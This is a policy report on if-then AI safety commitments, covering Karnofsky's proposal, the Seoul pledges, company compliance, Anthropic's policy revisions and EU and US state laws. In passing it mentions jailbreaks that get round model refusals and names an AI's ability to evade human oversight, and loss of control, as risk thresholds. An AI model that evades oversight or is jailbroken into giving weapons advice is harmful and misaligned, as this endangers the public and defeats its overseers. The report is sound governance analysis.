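# Can if-then AI safety commitments be made internationally binding and verifiable?

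## What if-then commitments are and what companies pledged in Seoul

In an if-then commitment, an AI developer names a dangerous capability that a future model might have and the protections such a model would need, and promises to hold the model back, or stop work on it, until those protections are ready. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as "frontier" AI, began publishing these commitments in 2023, usually as part of a safety framework, a longer document that sets out how the company will deal with severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists if-then commitments as a key part of these frameworks.

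Companies made these promises voluntarily, but many of the people who designed them hoped governments would later turn them into law, a step known as codification. This is harder to do across borders than in one country, because both the companies and the states they work in compete with one another.

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the idea in detail in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In its general form, a developer commits to having mitigations Y (measures that lower risk, such as blocking harmful requests) in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment or development if those mitigations are not ready in time.

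### The weapons-advice example

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of them want to. Karnofsky worries that a capable enough AI model would in effect give an expert adviser to anyone who wanted to make such a weapon. He proposes a two-part, if-then commitment to address this risk.

The "if" half names a tripwire capability, which companies more often call a capability threshold. Here it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests that the person likely has a college education but no deep expertise in the field, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A substantial chance is, for instance, anything above 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophic" open but offers the Covid-19 pandemic as one point of reference.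 These figures are rough, but they leave less room for disagreement than the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's framework of the time. Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model gives such assistance.

The "then" half consists of two protections. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice out of it, and may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get round nearly any refusal with the right pattern of dialogue, called a "jailbreak". Even if a company fixed that completely, anyone with the weights could still train the refusals away. A developer that publishes its weights therefore cannot meet the condition, though Karnofsky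 stops short of a flat rule against open release because open models also bring large benefits.

A developer that cannot provide both protections should neither deploy the model nor keep it. The commitment needs a safety buffer because no developer wants to discover this problem at the end of an expensive training run, and because evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are imprecise. In the ideal evaluation, testers would give some novices the model and others only ordinary resources, ask both groups to build the weapon, and count the successes. No one can run that test, so testers instead use laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials or, most often, sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be close. Testers can also fail to draw out a model's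 best performance, or mistake memorised answers for skill. Karnofsky therefore proposes requiring the protections when evaluations suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

Karnofsky quotes figures from Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its safety framework. Anthropic would test its models each time "effective compute" (roughly the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning threshold and the level that worried the company, so a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of that level.

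An easy test of a dangerous capability is reassuring only while models fail it. Karnofsky's follow-up that December, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Once a model passes, no practical test could show that it lacks the capability, and the developer should arguably act as though the danger were real. He also suggested six possible tripwires, of which two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, and the others are cheap mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. To qualify, a capability had to carry a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing over $10 billion. He called all of this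 a sketch, and noted that the companies had published their own thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

The company frameworks of 2024 varied in how firmly they tied the "if" to a specific "then". OpenAI said it would not deploy a model it still rated above "medium" risk after mitigations, or continue developing one above "high". Anthropic committed to pause whenever its models outpaced its safeguards. Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels but planned to choose the mitigations for each case by case. An outsider could, in principle, catch OpenAI or Anthropic breaking its commitment. It is hard to see how Google DeepMind could break its own, since it had not yet decided what each level required.

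### The case for writing the pledges into law

Karnofsky argues that someone who expects the weapons capability next year and someone who never expects it can both accept the same conditional promise. The first expects the promise to require costly protections soon, while the second expects to pay for little beyond the tests. This makes if-then commitments attractive in a polarised debate, but not to everyone. Karnofsky grants that no test will fully rule out a tripwire capability, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent will probably find the scheme too lax. Others doubt that anyone can usefully weigh the costs and benefits of a technology in advance.

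The rest of his argument lays out a sequence that starts with voluntary adoption. Over a year or two, companies find out which tests and protections are practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits follow. Regulators can then base rules on practices that have already worked, "imaginably" as soon as two or so years on. He published in September 2024, which put the two-year mark in September 2026. That month, six leading developers signed a commitment at the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The European Union has instead passed a law, the AI Act.

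METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made the same argument a year before Karnofsky's paper, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted rules that require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and that restrict a model when nothing else will contain the risk. It described company policies as a testbed for such rules, which should in time include industry standards, third-party audits, national regulation and international enforcement. It mentioned treaties and conditional sanctions as means of international enforcement. Some readers worried that METR was offering the policies in place of regulation. A month later, it reworded the page to say that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

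Anthropic took the same position. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, from November 2023, the company's chief executive told governments that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a replacement for it. Amodei did not want Anthropic's own policy copied into law, and expected it to be wrong in a number of ways. He wanted governments to take the best parts of several companies' policies and build testing and auditing regimes from them. A year later, in *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic conceded the central weakness of the voluntary stage, which was that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any company was following its own policy. It asked for laws requiring companies to publish their policies and test results, with some mechanism for checking that the statements were true. It said publication alone would not be enough, because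 a company could declare a very weak policy and keep to it. By June 2026, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, Amodei wanted more, including a narrow power for government to block the deployment of unsafe models.

These three sources have close ties, so their agreement does not amount to three independent judgments, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He worked with METR on the original idea, and METR thanks him for it on its page. A law modelled on if-then policies would also presumably cost less for a company that already has one.

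Under an if-then rule, a developer can continue work until a test shows danger, and does not have to show that its model is safe. A commenter under the published text of *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* complained that this still allows a race to ever more powerful AI. Amodei had partly addressed this objection by saying that, at the higher of the danger levels then sketched, Anthropic would probably need to make an "affirmative case" for safety.

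Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments alone to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. As a capability gets cheaper to build, more developers will have it, including some that have made no commitments. He concludes that if-then commitments will need regulation and likely international coordination, and that the rules should be stricter than those developers would write for themselves. He also thinks the method suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up from many small incidents. He revised his view of company pledges in 2026.

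The escape clause exists because of competition. It lets a company relax its commitment if competitors do not keep similar ones. In METR's version, a company might continue past its own limits if rivals were pressing ahead dangerously and it had tried every other way to stop them, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. The idea is still current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

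The clause is reasonable for a single careful company, since stopping alone might only hand the lead to someone reckless. But if every company has such a clause, one defector can release them all from their commitments. A law that covers every competitor would remove this excuse, which may be the best reason to write the commitments into law. Under a national law, however, companies could still use a rival abroad, beyond the law's reach, as an excuse.

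### What the companies signed in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, are the closest thing to a common international text. Sixteen companies signed them. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), and the others were Cohere, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

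In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in AGORA), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close its models come to them. It also agreed to explain how it would find and apply mitigations and what processes it would follow if a model reached a threshold. The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

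This is an if-then commitment in outline, though a looser one than Karnofsky's. A company may define its thresholds by capabilities, but also by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. It chooses the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may change its approach as the science develops if it explains why in public. The pledge has no escape clause about competitors, but a company hardly needs one because it is so free to revise its approach.

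The provisions on outside checking are the weakest part of the commitments. Companies promise to disclose publicly how they carry out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should share the withheld detail with trusted actors "as appropriate". Under the last paragraph, they should also explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks and in judging whether a company follows its framework. A company could satisfy that paragraph by explaining that no outsider takes part. The commitments give inspectors no right of entry and set no penalty for breaking them.

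The text was loose enough for sixteen companies to sign, and for people to welcome it for different reasons and see different next steps. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* collects their statements. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said the commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" but was a step toward an international regime. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, saw a foundation for domestic regulation. OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

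Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory. A separate set of AI Safety Commitments had already appeared in China, with similar language and promises on adversarial testing, transparency and internal safety structures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought this similarity could help companies worldwide converge on common practice. Twelve of the twenty signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

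### What Paris and New Delhi did with the pledges

States also made a pledge in Seoul, and it mattered more for an international agreement than the companies' pledges did. On 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. They named help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight as likely cases. The United States signed, while China attended but did not sign. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common "if" condition to which they could later attach legal obligations.

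The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. It mentions the company pledges only once, in a sentence praising the two earlier summits, where the signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched there" (text published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada). CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how France moved the focus from safety to "action", meaning adoption of the technology. China signed this time, along with 57 other countries, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. According to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), the British government wanted more on national security and global governance, while the American vice president warned against excessive regulation.

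A year later, the pledges were absent from the summit in New Delhi. Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the four summit declarations and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The Delhi declaration, in the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and does not mention thresholds or Seoul. Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Thirteen companies signed new commitments there to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but neither is an if-then commitment.

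The summit's official outcome does not show that governments had lost interest in the risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that people discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome. The declaration won broad agreement once it contained no commitments that a signatory could fail to meet. The American delegation had rejected centralised oversight outright, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

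In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French group CeSIA said the call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The next summit in the series is due in Geneva in 2027.

### Pledge, law and treaty

The Seoul commitments are international in that companies from several countries signed them, but they create no obligations between states.

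A company's pledge is a promise about its own conduct. The company can rewrite it, and the usual consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. A national law applies to companies within the state's jurisdiction whether or not they agree, and is fully binding if a regulator or court can act on a breach. It has little effect on developers that work and sell elsewhere. A treaty binds states, and reaches companies only through what each state then does at home, usually by passing a law. A treaty on if-then commitments would therefore need both the international agreement and national measures to work. Each state would also want to know whether the others were really holding their own companies to the rule, a problem that pledges and national laws don't raise in the same form. Governments sign summit declarations as statements of intent, and no one can enforce them.

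Karnofsky, METR and Anthropic want to write the commitments into national law, and at least Karnofsky and METR want some form of international enforcement to follow. Others want to keep the commitments voluntary, as the White House chose to do in September 2026, because they think the science is too young and the competition too fierce for fixed rules. A third camp wants to prohibit the most dangerous work by drawing red lines that developers could not cross, whatever mitigations they had in place.

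The choice depends largely on three questions. The first is whether companies keep such pledges when doing so is expensive. If they do, the case for compulsion is weaker. The second is whether governments will bind their own developers while rivals abroad face no such limits. The third is whether one state could verify another's compliance without seeing secrets that no government or company would hand over. A prohibition needs an answer to the third question as much as an if-then treaty does.

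## Whether companies have kept the pledges

The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten of the sixteen original signatories had done so by then, if a draft from xAI counts. Magic and Nvidia, two of the four companies that joined that month, also have frameworks, which brings the total to the twelve that METR listed in December 2025. The number does not seem to have grown since, as Williams and Freund still counted twelve in March 2026 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI.

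METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The six include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral, the only one based in the European Union. IBM and Samsung also fall short, IBM because it has only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung because its framework covers AI that runs on devices.

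### Frameworks too vague to break

A company can also publish a framework without meeting the whole pledge. About a week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen companies had missed at least one component of the pledge. It named Mistral, which had no framework, as well as Meta and xAI, which had published something.

In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had all three elements of a complete if-then commitment. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had a complete commitment, regardless of how firmly it was worded.

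In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on risk management, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use at its peers would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. The standard is demanding, and a low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. More worryingly, SaferAI found that the commitments are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept them.

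In 2025, researchers scored the sixteen companies that had signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored each company on its public actions. The average company earned little more than half the marks, and the weakest area was the protection of model weights. Companies have reasons to keep security measures private, so some of the low marks may reflect a lack of disclosure more than neglect, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

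The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and had to take companies' statements as true. The institute is also an advocacy group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. One of the index's sources, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, was last updated in September 2025, which leaves one fewer independent tracker to compare with the index.

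The index grades safety frameworks separately. These are the results for the Seoul signatories it covers, with the main gap in each case, according to the Future of Life Institute:

| Company | Grade for framework | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- | Withdrew its commitment to pause alone |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leadership can overrule the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C | Names no clear body with authority to halt a deployment |
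| Meta | C- | Discloses no performance thresholds for chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | D | Sets numerical thresholds but ties no specific safeguards to them |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | D- | No framework |
| Mistral | F | No framework |

Only the last two rows show a company plainly breaking a promise. The others mostly concern what a policy permits. For instance, xAI's framework allows that the expected benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark, so a bad test result need not prevent a release. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) rated xAI's framework "substantially implemented", drawing on companies' own survey answers. The following summer, the institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a policy that requires very little is easy to implement.

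### Clauses about competitors

The index reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. All four are among the six companies whose frameworks had the full if-then structure. Several of the changes depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's clause is the more precise of the two that the Future of Life Institute describes for Anthropic's main rivals. Its April 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in light of the risks that other companies' models already create, but only if the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the others'. An outsider could check the public acknowledgement, but would struggle to check whether the overall risk had risen. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons,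 a second such model may add little risk, so each new release makes the next one easier to justify.

Google DeepMind has more discretion under its April 2026 framework, which recommends a security level for each capability threshold and allows external release once "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. One reviewer thought the company had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. Reviewers also complained that none of the developers has to apply its commitments strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices. OpenAI does specify what it would have to do before relaxing a safeguard.

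Anthropic had been widening its own escape clause for years. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version required only that a competitor be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause commitment above it was unconditional.

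### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, drops the company's commitment to pause if its models outpace its safeguards. Williams and Freund compared it with the old policy and found that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections; the changes concern what the company would do in the future.

Version 3.0 turned several of Anthropic's former duties into "industry-wide recommendations", which the company says it will promote but does not promise to follow alone. One is RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights. Another concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Previously, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.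 Version 3.0 removed this duty and the threshold that triggered it. The only threshold left is a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic replaced the old duties with two kinds of document. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and giving its reasons for continuing. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable, and explicitly not hard commitments. An outside party will check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's better protections where the cost is comparable.

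Anthropic used to start from strong protections, with an escape clause that let it lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker protections and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five in 2026. The Seoul commitments allow such revisions if the company explains them.

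### Karnofsky's defence and his critics

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3 of its policy. He had wanted the change since February 2025 and doesn't present it as a sad necessity. He thinks the old policy did some good, and credits it with much of Anthropic's progress in blocking jailbreaks on weapons questions, because it made this a company-wide goal and got help from teams that had other priorities. This is an insider's testimony, but it is some of the best evidence that a voluntary pledge can change what a company does.

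The next goals would have required Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed attackers, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the capabilities that triggered this requirement within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He argues that people work hard toward difficult but achievable targets. With this one, staff could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never applied.

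He also thinks the policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would force it to stop or slow down, which he saw as a great sacrifice for little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the capability or that the protections were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. This is a serious problem for any if-then scheme in which the developer runs the tests. Removing the requirement to stop or slow down is one way to relieve the pressure, and having someone other than the developer judge the tests is another.

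The third argument is about evidence. In its original proposal, METR assumed that a company invoking its escape clause could point to an immediate danger and rouse governments to act. Karnofsky now believes there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot convince others that it is high. Anthropic switched on stronger weapons safeguards in May 2025 because it could not adequately show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky says a company that stopped at such a point would look alarmist and nobody would follow it.

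A company that paused alone would also lose ground. Karnofsky thinks some developers close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that the company in front has more credibility when it proposes that everyone slow down. He can imagine circumstances in which stopping alone would be right, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them in advance. He says a unilateral pause was never a core goal of if-then policies, and he doesn't believe any frontier company will slow down significantly because of such a policy. Karnofsky helped invent if-then commitments, and here he comes close to conceding that companies won't keep voluntary ones when doing so would put them at a serious disadvantage.

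Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and then warmed to it. They agree that the competition problem is real, and they would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, especially for what they reveal about models that only Anthropic's staff can use. Still, they think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the retreat but not the added transparency. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, be pushing harder for it.

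A less forgiving critic, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The complaint is partly about trust, because Anthropic benefited from appearing to be bound and then explained that it never fully had been. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but argues that people should judge a revision on its merits and not treat every loosening as a betrayal. That is a fair approach to improving a policy, but it does not help a competitor or foreign government that needs to know today what Anthropic will do in a year.

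### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier, METR had estimated in an independent assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

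In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

These events give mixed support to Karnofsky's claim that lower stakes lead to more honest assessments. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, which it would have had strong reason to avoid doing under the old policy. But it had understated the acceleration a few months earlier, when the stakes were already low.

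Declaring the threshold met had modest consequences. Under version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. For version 3.2, the Future of Life Institute lists five practices:

- exploring new security measures
- monitoring AI development inside the company
- assessing alignment systematically
- attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses
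- publishing a risk report with external scrutiny

A company can do all of these while it trains its next model. Anthropic's policy did not require a pause, unless the later revisions added that requirement.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would nonetheless delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. No specific incident had prompted the decision, which he described as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay therefore looks like a separate choice from the threshold announcement less than three weeks earlier.

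The old policy would have required far more. Anthropic says it met the threshold it had previously used to define its highest level of AI research capability. According to Karnofsky, reaching that level without the required protections would have meant a pause or slowdown of unknown length. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

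The delay is some evidence that a leading company may slow down alone, but Anthropic chose its length and could have chosen not to delay at all. After some earlier temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Amodei now wants something similar from governments. Ortutay reports that, in the essay announcing the delay, he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would write an if-then commitment into law, and it is stricter than the policy Anthropic now applies to itself.

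## Whether governments are making the pledges binding

The European Union and several American states have turned parts of the companies' pledges into law, mainly the duty to write a safety framework and follow it. Few of these laws specify what must happen when a model reaches a dangerous capability. No treaty requires states to hold their developers to if-then commitments.

### Laws in Europe and the American states

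The table includes one failed bill, California's SB 1047, because it shows what lawmakers left out of the laws that passed. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

| Measure | Status | Main duty | Outside audit | Threshold and power to stop a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has had power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | No general requirement | Duties start at 10²⁵ training operations; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
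| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, from July 2025; one way to comply with the Act | Write and follow a framework | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Company sets risk tiers and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Follow a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down | Annual | Would have barred release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
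| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | None | Company sets thresholds; no power to stop a model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None | Company sets thresholds; no power to stop a model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual, from 2028 | Much as in California |

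The three state laws that passed mostly hold a company to its own policy. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to spot catastrophic risk, but the developer picks them. It can also change them if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. California can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing one. Under the Seoul commitments, nobody could punish a company even for breaking a promise. California's inability to punish withdrawal is a serious gap, because the leading companies have more often rewritten their pause commitments than openly broken them.

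The state fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first one. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under SB 1047, the largest fine for a first serious violation would have been 10 percent of what the developer spent on training compute.

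SB 1047 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature passed a similar bar in the RAISE Act in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the act closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

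The EU Code goes further. A company that signs its safety chapter must examine four named risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For each, it must define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, which makes this a complete if-then commitment. The company must also give its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

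The company still draws the tiers and decides what is acceptable, but under the AI Act the Commission can require further mitigations or order a model off the European market. This applies even to companies that never signed the Code. The Commission has much less power over a model that a developer trains in California and uses only inside the company. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Anthropic declared met in November, concerns that kind of use.

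### Britain's missing bill

Britain hosted the first AI summit and co-hosted the second, but it has no comparable law. Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and the new government repeated the promise in softer terms in the King's Speech that July. It has not introduced a bill.

Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined in October 2026 to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass human control, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks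 a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as a prohibition. Narayan's argument also barely addresses models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has worked harder on an international agreement. At the United Nations in September, he offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November, he called for agreement on four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers, and said Britain would use its G20 presidency next year to seek a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, published as the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), includes only one bill, which concerns cyber security. If the compact became binding, Britain would probably still need a domestic law to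 apply it to companies.

### What the companies want from lawmakers

Meta has resisted codification the most. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU Code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI and Google also opposed SB 1047, preferring federal rules, but both signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the if-then commitment, and Elon Musk had supported SB 1047. Anthropic signed the whole Code and had said that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

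By mid-2026, some of the leaders were asking for stronger measures. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. These reviews would start as voluntary and could become binding, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. In June, Anthropic had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

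Congress has not passed a law making the pledges binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a power no American law now gives it. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

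Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, was narrower. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The government could rarely meet that test in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where the evidence is inconclusive. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that wording. The rule Amodei asked for in November, with fixed capability thresholds, would be stronger.

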